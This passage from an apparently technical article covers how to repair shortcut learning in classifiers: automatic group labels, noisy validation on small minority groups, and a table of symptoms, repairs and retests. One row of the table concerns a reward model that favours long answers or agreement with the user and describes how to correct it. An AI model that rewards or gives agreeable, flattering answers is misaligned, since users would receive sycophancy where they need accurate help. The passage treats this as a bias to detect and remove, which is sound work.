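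All the methods except counterfactual distillation need group labels. The researchers tried to produce the labels automatically by clustering heatmaps that show which parts of each image influenced the prediction, but this worked well only for simple synthetic squares. In four of the nine cases, it gave no usable labels. Sometimes it grouped images by another feature, such as a black bar on some tissue slides. With these automatic labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on the follicles, below the unrepaired model's 72.5%.

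Validation was also unreliable. A minority group with two validation images can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. One changed prediction in that group moves the mean over four groups by 12.5 points, more than the difference between most of the methods. Collecting more minority images for validation may therefore help more than trying another repair.

### Choosing a repair and testing it again

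Each retest needs data that played no part in fitting the repair or choosing its settings.

| Symptom | Repair to try | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| On balanced data, a classifier on an earlier layer beats one on the last representation | Keep the earlier layer and its classifier | Measure every group's accuracy on new shifted data |
| Core and spurious features occupy different parts of the image, but a new last layer still responds to both | Retrain the pooling with the last layer | Replace the object and the background separately; include images where they overlap |
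| The model uses a known concept that a linear probe can read | Apply LEACE, fitted to balanced data or within a class | Check the common groups as well as the rare ones; train a non-linear probe if later layers are non-linear |
| Fine-tuning changes answers on unrelated topics | Inspect the strongest weight pattern, then block it with GRASP | Ask many new unrelated questions; compare task performance with the original model too |
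| A reward model favours length or agreement | Train it on factors separated from the bias | Compare equally good answers that differ only in the bias, and better answers that happen to be longer |
| Minority examples are almost absent | Collect more, or generate counterfactual images and have an expert label them | Test on real minority images, with enough of them to measure accuracy |
| No layer supports good worst-group accuracy | Retrain the whole network on more varied data | Repeat the full set of shift tests, including shortcuts that the old model did not use |
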